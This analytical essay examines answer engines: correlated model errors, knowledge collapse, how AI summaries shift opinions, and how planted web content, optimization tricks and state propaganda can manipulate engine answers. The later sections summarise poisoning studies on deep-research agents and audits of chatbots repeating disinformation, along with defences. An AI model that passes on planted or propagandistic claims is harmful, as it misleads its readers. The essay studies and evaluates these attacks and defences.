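Shared errors can hurt a group even when every member benefits from the engine. Suppose 101 people decide by majority vote whether a new bypass would reduce traffic in their town. Each looks into it alone and has a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent. On average about 61 of them are right, and the number seldom falls below 51, so the majority is right about 98% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this effect in the eighteenth century.

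Now suppose they all ask one answer engine that is right 90% of the time, and believe it. Each person's chance of being right rises from 60% to 90%, but they are now all right or all wrong together, so the majority is also right 90% of the time. The group makes the wrong decision five times as often as before.

The result depends heavily on how accurate people are without the engine. If each person has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right only about 84% of the time, and deferring to the engine makes both individuals and the group more accurate. Once individual accuracy passes about 56%, deferring still helps individuals but makes the group less accurate.

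The group's accuracy rises and then falls as the share of people who defer grows from none to all. The assumption is again that people are right 60% of the time on their own.

| People who defer to the engine | Average person is right | Majority is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60% | 98% |
| 5 | 61% | 99% |
| 10 | 63% | 98% |
| 20 | 66% | 93% |
| 30 | 69% | 90% |
| 101 | 90% | 90% |

A little deference helps because the engine is better than any one person. The best way to combine independent sources is to weight each by the logarithm of its odds of being right. The engine's odds are 9 to 1 and a person's are 1.5 to 1, so the engine should count as ln 9 / ln 1.5, or about 5.4 people. When 30 people defer to it, it counts as 30, which is far too much. If it is wrong, at least 51 of the other 71 people would have to be right to outvote it, which happens about 3% of the time.

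The calculation assumes a yes-or-no question with a right answer, equal votes, no discussion, and an engine that tells everyone the same thing. The result depends mostly on two further assumptions. The first is that people's errors are independent without the engine, which is doubtful if they use a results list. If all 101 people opened the same first result, and that page was right 75% of the time, the majority would also be right 75% of the time, and the engine would be better on every measure.

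The second assumption is that people have the same 60% chance of being right on every question. Suppose instead that they are right 75% of the time on half of all questions and 45% of the time on the other half, where a popular misconception misleads them. The average is still 60%, but the majority is almost always right on the first half and right only about 16% of the time on the second. That makes it right 58% of the time overall, which is far worse than the engine. So deferring to the engine makes the group less accurate mainly when people reach their views independently and are more likely to be right than wrong. Local knowledge about a bypass may well meet those conditions, but beliefs about whether antibiotics work against a cold probably don't.

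Where the loss is real, nobody has much reason to prevent it, because a voter who gives up the engine becomes 30 percentage points less likely to be right, and one independent vote among 101 makes almost no difference to the result. Better engines may make this worse. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) describes an "accuracy paradox", in which a more accurate system leads people to trust it more blindly, which weakens the checks that would catch its remaining errors. The paradox has a limit in the bypass example, because an engine that was right 99% of the time would be more accurate than even the independent crowd.

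### Whether the models make the same mistakes

People could keep some of the benefit of a crowd by using different engines. If voters were split evenly among three engines, each 90% accurate and with independent errors, the majority would be right about 97% of the time. If the three engines failed on the same questions, the majority would be right 90% of the time, the same as with one engine.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. It considers only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, which excludes agreement that arises because both are right. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among three wrong answers. Among 349 models on another, the figure was 42%,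 compared with about 13% by chance.

Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One of Google's models and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. On those questions, a reader who turned to the other model for a second opinion would almost always have got the same wrong answer again.

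When answer engines tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right. Suppose two engines are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options. If they err independently and choose at random among the wrong options, their agreement should raise the reader's confidence from 80% to 98%. If they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both are wrong, it should raise confidence only to 96%. If the second engine is also wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, the figure falls to 92%. Agreement still raises confidence in that case, but a reader who relies on the 98% figure will be wrong about four times as often as expected when the engines agree.

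Models that judge alike can also exclude the same people or arguments everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview, whereas almost everyone would have got at least one if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of the applicants without interviews were presumably poor candidates whom every firm should have rejected. But every engine could also rank a good minority argument low, and a reader who tried several engines would then not come across it.

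Nikhil Garg, a member of that team, later co-wrote a paper that puts such findings in doubt. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that any claim that models agree too much requires a baseline for how much independent models would agree, and that researchers have to choose this baseline.

Two unconnected models can be right or wrong together more often than their overall accuracy would suggest, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose each model answers 95% of easy questions and 55% of hard ones correctly, and half the questions are hard. Each is right 75% of the time overall, so a researcher who ignored difficulty would expect them to be right or wrong together on 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, of questions. The actual figure is 70.5%, and the researcher would mistake the extra 8 points for evidence that the models were alike.

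When Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two leaderboards with a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty, much of the apparent similarity disappeared, and some pairs of models even seemed to agree slightly less than independent ones would. But the difficulty estimates come from the models' own answers, so if every model has the same blind spot, questions about it will look hard. For example, the similarity among OpenAI's models appeared only when the researchers added models from other companies. On the leaderboard of 71 models, they couldn't tell whether the agreement came from shared blind spots or from hard questions. On the larger leaderboard, models clustered by developer and family in a way that difficulty didn't explain, so some of the similarity there is probably real.

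This dispute matters more for diagnosing the failures than for readers. Someone who asks a second engine gets no help if it also fails, whether because it resembles the first or because the question is hard. But people struggle with hard questions too, so any group faces part of what seems to be a special danger of AI.

Forecasting can show whether people have picked up the models' errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from Metaculus, a forecasting website. All three models overestimated the probability of events, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and their errors had a mean correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together. By the standard formula, three forecasters with that correlation are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent ones,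 though Spiro gives the figure as 1.3.

The figure of 0.77 exaggerates how alike the models are. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, coded as 1 or 0, and all three models faced the same outcomes. Two people forecasting coin tosses, each giving an unrelated number close to 50%, would both be about 50 percentage points too low when the coin lands heads and about 50 too high when it lands tails. If their forecasts typically vary by 10 percentage points, their errors correlate at 0.96. The figure again needs a fairer baseline, such as the correlation between people who forecast the same questions separately. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but they come from other research.

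Spiro then looked at 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models', but only about as much as expected if both were moving towards the truth. This is weak evidence that models don't influence people's beliefs, because the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts were much more accurate than any of the models'. The later crowd forecasts were from early 2023, when people could have used only the first ChatGPT, but Spiro compared them with forecasts from models released later.

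A third result suggests why imitation would be hard to spot. Before ChatGPT, people's errors followed nearly the same pattern across subject areas as the models' errors. For example, both people and models overrated the chance of technological events by 25 points. Spiro infers that the models learned existing human biases from what people had written, and may now confirm them. With only five subject areas, the match could be a coincidence, but the explanation is plausible. The explanation also weakens the case for the independent crowd, since the popular misconceptions that mislead a majority are the ones most likely to appear in a model's training data.

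In all of these tests, models answered without searching the web. Answer engines retrieve pages, and different engines retrieve quite different ones. This should make their mistakes less alike, unless the pages were copied from one another.

### Knowledge collapse

A longer-term worry is that people will stop using information that answer engines leave out, even if it remains openly available. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they think is worth looking for.

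Peterson's argument rests on a simulation that represents the truth about a subject as a bell-shaped curve, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. In each round, 25 people can buy a sample from the whole curve at full price, like someone who reads a book, buy a cheaper AI sample that comes only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the middle, or learn nothing. The latest 100 samples make up public knowledge. People earn more when their sample brings public knowledge closer to the truth, and they use earlier rounds to estimate which kind of sample will earn them more.

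Peterson measures the distance between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0, for identical curves, to 1, for curves that don't overlap. The distance ended at 0.09 when AI samples cost the same as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper, and 0.40 when they were half price. Peterson describes the result at the 20% discount as 2.3 times further from the truth. Public knowledge becomes less accurate in this model even though AI only makes some knowledge cheaper.

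Several conditions in the model can prevent or limit this narrowing. Rare knowledge becomes more valuable as it grows scarcer, so people who are quick to notice this return to the full-price source. If the AI samples reach two standard deviations from the mean, the effect is minimal. The narrowing continues from one generation to the next only if each generation takes what it finds as the full range of what there is to know. Without that assumption, public knowledge loses its tails but narrows no further.

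Much therefore depends on how narrow AI answers are. A limit of 0.75 standard deviations means that AI never passes on about the outer 40% of what is known, which seems too strict for an engine that can retrieve an obscure page when someone asks the right question. Retrieval also considerably widened the range of claims in the count described earlier. Some evidence does support the general tendency towards narrower answers, though. Peter and colleagues asked models from eight families for the best solutions to climate change, and compared each model before and after post-training, the stage at which developers teach it to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Post-training narrowed the range of solutions, while a model specialised in climate questions helped to preserve a broader range.

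A newer model leads to a similar conclusion without assuming that AI is narrow. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) assume that people who work out their own problems also add a little to what everyone knows. The man with the bad knee might compare treatments for his own sake and then post what he learned. If AI gives him good personal advice, he doesn't make the comparison or write the post. In this model, general knowledge eventually vanishes if people readily give up such effort and the advice is accurate enough, even though the advice stays good. People in the model are best off when AI is moderately accurate.

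*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of that model, objects that the model's result depends on how readily people give up effort, which nobody has measured, and that the model assumes AI can't produce general knowledge of its own. That assumption looks especially fragile. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), written at Google, Marchal, Chan and colleagues expect AI systems to generate and test scientific hypotheses independently, although they also warn of "epistemic drift" if such systems are poorly aligned with human standards of knowledge.

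Both models describe what could happen under certain conditions, and neither is evidence that it is happening. But one route to collapse requires few conditions. *RAG Collapse* (2026) finds that when engines retrieve text they wrote, their answers narrow. It points out that human writers can cause the same problem. If a journalist asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and writes up its list in their own words, an engine may later cite the article as a source, and software that detects AI-written text would not flag it.

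### How far a summary moves opinion

Concentration would matter much less if answers had little influence on readers. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) measured that influence in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. (They are not the team that audited claims in AI Overviews.) In April 2025 they showed 2,004 American adults a mock results page about raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had twelve results in random order, four stressing benefits, four stressing harms and four neutral. Most participants also saw an AI summary of about 100 words at the top or in the middle of the page, and the rest saw only the results.

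The researchers instructed GPT-4o to write summaries that mentioned only the benefits or only the harms of the practice, using nothing but the headlines and extracts already on the page. Participants then rated the practice on scales such as harmful to beneficial.

| Outcome, on a six-point scale | Shift after a summary of benefits | Shift after a summary of harms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attitude to the practice | 0.38 | 0.40 |
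| Intention to do it | 0.15 (may be chance) | 0.35 |
| Views on restricting it | 0.06 (may be chance) | 0.34 |

All the shifts were towards the side the summary took. Attitudes moved by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If opinion on raw milk were evenly divided and followed a bell curve, a shift of that size would move about 10 in every 100 people across the midpoint. The effects on what people intended to do and which policies they supported were weaker, and clear only for summaries of harms.

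Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top increased its effect on attitudes, though the increase was clear only for summaries of harms. The move made no detectable difference to the other outcomes. Summaries of benefits had more effect on people who said they knew little about the subject and on those who trusted AI in general.

Participants without a summary had the same information and spent about as long on the page, so the summaries changed minds by selecting and repeating facts that were already there. But the participants could not click on anything and hadn't chosen the subject. They also answered the questions straight afterwards, so the experiment can't show how long the effect lasts. It tested the effect of slanted summaries and didn't measure how slanted real ones are. An Overview that gave both the benefits and the harms of raw milk might not change opinions on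 average.

### What Google's ranking could already do

Defenders of answer engines can reply that this influence is not new. Google decided what most people read long before it wrote any answers, and it could have swayed them through the order of its links alone.

The best-known evidence comes from *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015). In five experiments in the United States and India, undecided voters saw search results ordered to favour one candidate. The biased rankings shifted voting preferences by 20% or more, and simple disguises, such as placing one result for the opponent near the top, could keep people from noticing the bias. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment with new participants and found a shift of 39.0%.

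These percentages measure the increase in the number of people who favour the candidate, so if 50 voters in 100 start on that side, a shift of 39% brings the total to about 70. Much of the research also used foreign elections about which the participants knew almost nothing. According to Brookings' *can search results swing an election*, the increase was about 12% among voters in India during a real election, which would bring 50 voters to 56. Brookings adds that not every voter looks up candidates on a search engine, and that the calculations of how many elections this could decide assume the same effect on every undecided voter.

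The later experiments on answer boxes allow a direct comparison of a ranking with an answer, because Epstein and colleagues tested both with the same two Australian candidates.

| What participants saw | Increase in votes for the favoured candidate |
| --- | --- |
| Biased ranking, no answer box | 44.1% |
| Biased ranking and a box with the same bias | 48.7% |
| Neutral ranking and a biased box | 38.6% |

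A biased box alone had nearly as much effect as a biased ranking alone, and adding the box to the ranking made a difference small enough to be due to chance. On these figures, a company that already controlled the ranking would gain little power to sway voters by also writing the answer. That supports the defenders' reply, at least for deliberate bias.

But the people the ranking influenced had put in some effort. Those who saw only the ranking spent about four minutes and opened more than four pages on average, which is more than most people do at home. A ranking has less influence on someone who opens a single page and almost none on someone who opens no pages, while an answer influences people without a click.

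Synthesis also lets a company promote a view without finding pages that support it. To favour raw milk through its ranking, Google would need to find pages that favour raw milk and put them first, and readers would still get those pages' own arguments and any reservations they included. Xu, Dash and colleagues got opposite summaries from the same twelve results by changing an instruction. A model can also introduce errors by accident when it misreads an accurate page.

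A biased ranking may be more insidious than a biased answer box in one respect, because noticing the bias may not protect people from it. Among people who saw a biased ranking, those who noticed the bias moved further towards the favoured candidate than those who didn't, by 68.8% compared with 39.5%. When the ranking was neutral and the box was biased, those who noticed moved less, by 12.5% compared with 44.4%. Only 23 people noticed the biased box, so this needs repeating, but it makes sense. Readers can discount a statement they find suspicious, such as "Julia Gillard is the better candidate", but an order of links contains no claim for them to dispute, and the pages behind it may seem to prove it right.

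Readers are less likely to become suspicious if every engine they try agrees. Support for the favoured candidate rose by 43.8% after a simulated voice assistant gave one slanted answer, and by 65.8% after it gave six with the same slant. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* describes similar research in which the effects of repeated exposure added up. If engines share a bias, someone who checks one against another may become more convinced while gaining hardly any evidence.

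Answer engines may have spread influence over belief among more companies. For two decades, Google had no close rival in ranking search results. OpenAI has never run a search engine of Google's size, yet ChatGPT now answers more queries a day than Bing. People who divide their questions between Google and ChatGPT now depend on two companies instead of one. Whether the two are independent sources depends on how often they are wrong about the same things.

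## The payoff from manipulating the answer

People who don't own an answer engine can still change its answers by changing the pages it draws on. A maker of standing desks might pay for forum posts that praise its desks, and a government might put false news stories on sites that look independent. Critics argue that manipulators gain more from this when readers get one written answer than when they choose from a list.

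### Optimization, advertising and manipulation

Manipulation here means deceiving an answer engine or its readers so that the engine passes on a claim, for instance with invented statistics, fake customers or instructions hidden in a page. A hospital that rewrites its leaflet on knee operations so that engines can find and quote it, without changing the medical claims, is optimizing the page. A labelled advertisement also tries to persuade, but readers can see that someone paid for it. If Google slanted its own answers, that would be a different problem, because the bias would come from the engine's owner and spam filters would not stop it.

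Technique alone doesn't separate honest optimization from manipulation. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, reviews 45 studies and points out that helpful rewrites and hidden instructions both work by changing the text the model reads. Martinez would judge them by whether the text is truthful, keeps its original meaning, discloses its purpose and contains no hidden instructions.

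A manipulator can try to influence what an engine retrieves or what its model learns in training. A planted page can affect answers as soon as the engine retrieves it, but it stops working if it disappears or drops in the ranking. Text in the training data can affect answers even when the model doesn't search, but the manipulator has to wait for a new model, and a few pages are a tiny share of its training data.

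A government that controls the press can supply far more than a few pages. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes research published in *Nature* in which models answered questions about China's government and leaders more positively in Chinese than in English. The researchers attribute this to the government's control of the media, and found the same pattern in other countries with little media freedom. Most manipulators lack this power, so most of the evidence concerns retrieval.

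### A simple model

The manipulator's expected payoff is roughly:

Payoff = N × r × b × v − c

N is the number of people who ask the question, r is the chance that the claim reaches any given one of them, and b is the chance that someone it reaches believes it. Each believer is worth v to the manipulator, and the whole effort costs c.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose 100,000 people ask whether standing desks help with back pain, and a desk seller has planted a fake review. With a list of results, 5% of people open the review, and half of those believe it. With an answer engine, the review's claim appears in 30% of the answers. Each believer is worth $1 to the seller, and planting the review costs $2,000.

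| Format | People reached | Share who believe it | Believers | Payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Results list | 5,000 | 50% | 2,500 | $500 |
| Answer that states the claim plainly | 30,000 | 50% | 15,000 | $13,000 |
| Answer that hedges the claim | 30,000 | 5% | 1,500 | −$500 |

If readers believe the answer as readily as the page, the answer produces six times as many believers as the list. Profit rises more, 26-fold, because the cost stays the same. But if the answer is worded "one manufacturer claims" and belief falls to a tenth, it produces only 0.6 times as many believers, and the seller loses money. With these figures, the answer produces more believers than the list as long as belief stays above a sixth of its level on the list.

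The critics' charge therefore depends on quantities that researchers can measure. One of them, r, is the probability that the engine retrieves the planted text multiplied by the probability that the model uses the text once retrieved. Much of the research measures only the second probability.

### What optimization can do

Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term "generative engine optimization" in 2023 for writing or placing web content so that answer engines cite or repeat it. Marketers often quote their finding that it can raise a page's visibility by "up to 40%". Martinez traces this figure to an experiment with 10,000 queries. For each query, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the top five pages from Google and rewrote one of them in various ways. Adding quotations raised that page's share of the answer from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative increase of about 41%. They measured the share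 in words, giving more weight to words near the start of the answer.

The model already had the page, so the experiment doesn't show whether an engine would have found it. The shares also have to add up to 100%, so a page can gain only if others lose, and five competitors who all use the same method can't all gain from it. When the researchers added citations to a page, a page in fifth place gained 115%, while a page in first place lost 30%.

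Later work gives more reasons to doubt the payoff. According to Martinez's survey, general-purpose tricks transfer poorly between settings, competition can reduce the gains, and rewriting a page to attract citations can make it harder to retrieve. None of the surveyed studies shows a technique that improves a page's chance of being found across engines and over time.

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, tested newer engines with real web pages. They invented 80 brands and published six versions of each brand's product page, worded differently but with the same specifications and almost the same price, then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to rank the six. Versions produced by one rewriting method, CORE, came first for 66% to 76% of the brands, compared with the 17% expected by chance. But the researchers gave the engines the pages' addresses, so they too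 tested only what happens after retrieval.

The effect also varied by model. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the same texts directly, it ranked CORE's versions last on average. A manipulator who tunes a page for one engine may do worse on another.

Another method in the test added statistics to the product descriptions, which is one of the best-known kinds of optimization. A program that checked these descriptions against the specifications flagged all 80 for numbers that contradicted the specifications or had no basis in them.

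### Planted content

To estimate the whole of r, researchers have to let an engine run its own searches. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) did this with three open-source deep research agents, asking 176 questions on subjects such as restaurants, dating apps and how to cancel a subscription. They altered what the agents received, without posting anything on the web, to make it look as if someone had added a short passage promoting an invented product or business to a page on a site such as Reddit.

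The agents retrieved the altered page in 57% to 76% of runs, and 38% to 51% of the reports from those runs mentioned the invented name. The paper's summary presents the second range as the share of all reports, but that share was 22% to 37%. The hypothetical 30% in the desk example is therefore realistic for these agents on these subjects.

That figure is probably too high for most questions, because the researchers chose subjects where forum advice is common and manipulation could be lucrative. The agents also wrote with GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model. Even among these subjects, results varied a good deal. Agents that had retrieved the page mentioned an invented roadside assistance service in 45% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. On weight-loss supplements, the agents hardly ever retrieved the same forum page for different questions, perhaps because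 health authorities dominate those search results.

Other supplements were more vulnerable. After Zhang and colleagues released a draft of their paper, moderators of supplement forums on Reddit said people were already trying this on their forums. The researchers then asked one agent 460 questions about supplements with little good evidence behind them, and 10% of its reports named a compound that doesn't exist.

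The team couldn't test commercial products without putting false claims on the live web, which they considered unethical, so they counted citations instead. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only 0.4% of those from OpenAI's equivalent.

Mochizuki and Noguchi (2026), in *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, found a similar gap in political answers. They asked three models about the positions of American and Japanese parties and classified the sources by how hard it is for an outsider to publish there. Social platforms and self-published sites, the easiest category, supplied at most 0.1% of GPT-5's citations, but 12.9% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's in the United States and 17.2% in Japan. Telling the models about the user's political views made little difference.

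Mochizuki and Noguchi also conclude that answers about ruling parties are more exposed to manipulation than answers about opposition parties. In the United States, the Republican Party's own sites supplied 0.9% of the citations in Gemini's and Claude's answers about it, while opposition parties' own sites supplied about 20%. But three of the four American opposition parties in the study were the Greens, the Libertarians and the Constitution Party, so the gap may reflect a party's size more than whether it is in power. Most of the other citations about Republicans were to news media and similar organisations, which have editors and are harder to plant claims in than a forum. The study measured how vulnerable the answers were and did not test whether anyone had manipulated them.

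Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, tested commercial products. He posted a page on his own website that named him among the tech journalists best at eating hot dogs, and ChatGPT and Gemini soon repeated the claim. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's data shows a flat line for searches on the topic. In the payoff model, r was high because no other page covered the subject, but N was close to zero, so the trick itself was worth almost nothing.

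Companies use a more profitable version of this tactic. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain describes a study of searches for the best product of some kind. In about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a blog post in which a company had ranked itself first. Many people ask such questions, often when they are about to spend money.

### Propaganda and data voids

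Audits of state propaganda cover higher-stakes subjects. The best-known case is Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, believes the network aims to influence chatbots rather than readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The Decoder adds that one of the network's sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Such a site would hardly be worth running for its visitors alone, but it could be if chatbots repeated its stories to millions. Low traffic doesn't prove that this was the plan, since unsuccessful propaganda aimed at people also has few readers.

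NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 13 questions based on Russian disinformation, repeating each one from Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported the false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that called it disinformation. Their 5% figure comes from only 13 questions, so a different selection could have changed it considerably.

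Alyukov and colleagues think the cause is usually a data void, the same shortage of reliable pages that misled people who searched for false news stories. Nearly all the Pravda citations appeared in answers to narrow questions about details that only Pravda had covered. They argue that if Russia had successfully "groomed" the models by getting falsehoods into their training data, the citations would have appeared across all kinds of questions.

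That is reasonable evidence against an effect on training, but it is hardly evidence against planting pages for engines to retrieve. If a network publishes thousands of stories with details nobody else reports, engines have no other source for those details, so a manipulator would expect to succeed on narrow questions first. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create data voids deliberately. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting data voids. The data void explains how a false claim gets into an answer, but not whether someone intended it to.

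In the payoff model, a void raises r and lowers c, because the manipulator has no good pages to compete with. It usually also lowers N, since reporters tend to cover what many people ask about. Breaking news is an exception, because many people may ask a question before reliable reports exist.

Later audits, which used broader sets of false claims, found failure rates above 5%. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), the share of answers on news topics that contained false information rose from 18% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, as chatbots began answering questions they used to decline. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the figure above 28% for January 2026. The 2025 audit included questions that assumed the false claim was true and others designed to get around the models' safeguards, so an ordinary user would probably see fewer errors.

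*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) tested four assistants and found about 130 disinformation sources cited in answers about Russia and Ukraine. The assistants cited about 28,700 sources in total, most of them highly credible.

### Chatbots compared with lists

None of those audits ran the same questions through a results list. NPR and NewsGuard did so in July 2026. They took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them, and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. They put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines, three of which also showed AI summaries.

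The chatbots debunked the false stories about three quarters of the time. They left a story unchallenged less often than the results lists did, while the AI summaries did so more often than the lists. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the stories. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, and most of those summaries failed to debunk the story.

NPR's scoring favored lists. A list failed only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood, so it could pass with one good link in ninth place, though most readers would have opened something higher up. So for typical readers, the chatbots' advantage is probably larger than NPR found, and the summaries' disadvantage smaller. The comparison between individual products is less certain because there were only 30 questions.

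This result counts against the critics' charge. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, Gemini answered that the claim came from a Russian disinformation campaign. A propagandist gains nothing if a million people read that answer, and may lose some credibility. A results list can't provide this kind of commentary on its links.

Answers to the same question can still differ greatly between engines. When NPR asked ChatGPT how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, it replied that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. In a separate audit by NewsGuard, Microsoft's Copilot answered the question by citing an article that claimed 8 million signatures. The article came from a site in a network of fake news outlets reportedly controlled by the Chinese government.

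Failure rates also need careful interpretation because some audits count refusals as failures. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. A refusal leaves the reader uninformed, but it results from the chatbot owner's restrictions and doesn't pass on a planted claim.

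### Whether readers believe it

Much less is known about b. Experiments have shown that people often believe wrong or slanted answers at the top of a results page, but none compared how often people believe the same planted claim in an answer and on its original page.

Readers are probably more likely to believe a claim in an engine's answer than on the website it came from. Germain told Scientific American that a visitor to his website who reads that he is the world's greatest hot-dog-eating journalist might well think, "maybe he's biased". A reader who gets the claim from ChatGPT has less reason to suspect this, especially if the answer shows no link.

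Warnings should reduce belief, but engines don't always make them clear. Alyukov and colleagues looked at the 30 answers that cited Pravda sites without supporting the false claim, and found that about a third presented those sites as among "conflicting reports". This false balance may be all a propagandist needs, since making people unsure who shelled a monastery is nearly as useful as convincing them that Ukraine did.

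Warnings can also come too late. According to an answer NPR received from Meta AI, a French magazine had reported that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers were staying in France illegally. The magazine had published no such story. The answer included a warning that Meta AI had found no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph and again at the end. Readers who stopped after the first few lines would have missed both warnings.

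### How this differs from search spam

People have manipulated search rankings for decades by stuffing pages with keywords, buying links or mass-producing pages. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that the search engine optimization industry, honest and dishonest, is worth more than $80 billion a year. Defenses developed against search spam give answer engines some protection. In Aggarwal and colleagues' experiment, keyword stuffing lowered a page's share of the answer from 19.3% to 17.7%. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which the retrieval systems of AI search products removed traditional spam, but text aimed at the model still worked.

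An answer can repeat a claim from a page that no reader opens, and the manipulator doesn't need to own that page. A comment on a popular forum benefits from the forum's ranking, and it can affect the answers to many differently worded questions if the engine keeps retrieving the same discussion. In one case in Zhang and colleagues' study, an agent retrieved the same video for 11 different questions.

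Answer engines make some manipulation harder. The sources change from one run to the next, so a manipulator can't be sure that a claim that appears today will appear tomorrow. Spammers who depend on advertising also need visits, and a mention in an answer that nobody clicks earns them nothing. In the payoff model, v is close to zero for them but unchanged for a propagandist or a desk seller, who gains when someone believes the claim. Answer engines may therefore make some old kinds of spam less profitable while rewarding people who want to change beliefs.

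Manipulating answers has also become cheaper, because language models can write planted pages for very little money. But they also cut costs for honest publishers, and Allaham and Diakopoulos did not test how many of the AI-generated pages they found were meant to manipulate anyone.

### Defences

Google's main defence is its ordinary ranking. Schwartz quotes its statement that AI features are "integrated directly with Google's core Search ranking and quality systems", so a page that Google demotes as spam should also be less likely to reach an AI Overview. Google (2024) banned producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or machines write them. Google's current policy also counts "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses" as spam. According to PPC Land (2026), Google made this clarification on 15 May 2026, and it applied existing rules to AI answers without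 adding new ones. Outsiders have no good way to measure how much manipulation these rules stop.

An engine could ignore pages that users write. When Zhang and colleagues tried this with one research agent, an automated score for the quality of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They doubt that the score captures what was lost, because forums contain first-hand advice that official pages lack, such as how people managed to cancel a subscription. Filtering out odd-looking text didn't work either. The planted passages read more smoothly than genuine comments, so the filter would have removed the genuine ones.

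Fact-checking can't catch every kind of manipulation. Li and colleagues studied pages that keep their original facts but are rewritten with more figures and a more authoritative tone, so that models are more likely to rely on them. Their defence, GEO Defender, trains the system that ranks retrieved pages to rank such rewrites lower, and gives the model written guidance on which sources to rely on. Across seven kinds of attack and five models, it cut the attacks' average success rate from 50.32% to 6.20%, while preserving 94.12% of the answers' use of legitimate evidence.

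A cut of that size would change the result of the desk example. If the planted claim's chance of getting into an answer fell in the same proportion, from 30% to about 3.7%, the claim would reach fewer people through the answer than through the list, and produce only about 0.74 times as many believers. But real manipulators would adapt to the defence, which might also lower the ranking of an honest hospital that added figures to its leaflet.

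Good pages on neglected subjects would help against manipulators who rely on data voids. Researchers told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when reliable sources are scarce, and that fact-checks can greatly improve a model's answers once its training data includes them. But Allaham and Diakopoulos cite research showing that reputable news sites block AI companies' crawlers more often than sites containing misinformation do. Publishers who block crawlers to protect their work may make it easier for planted claims to get into answers.
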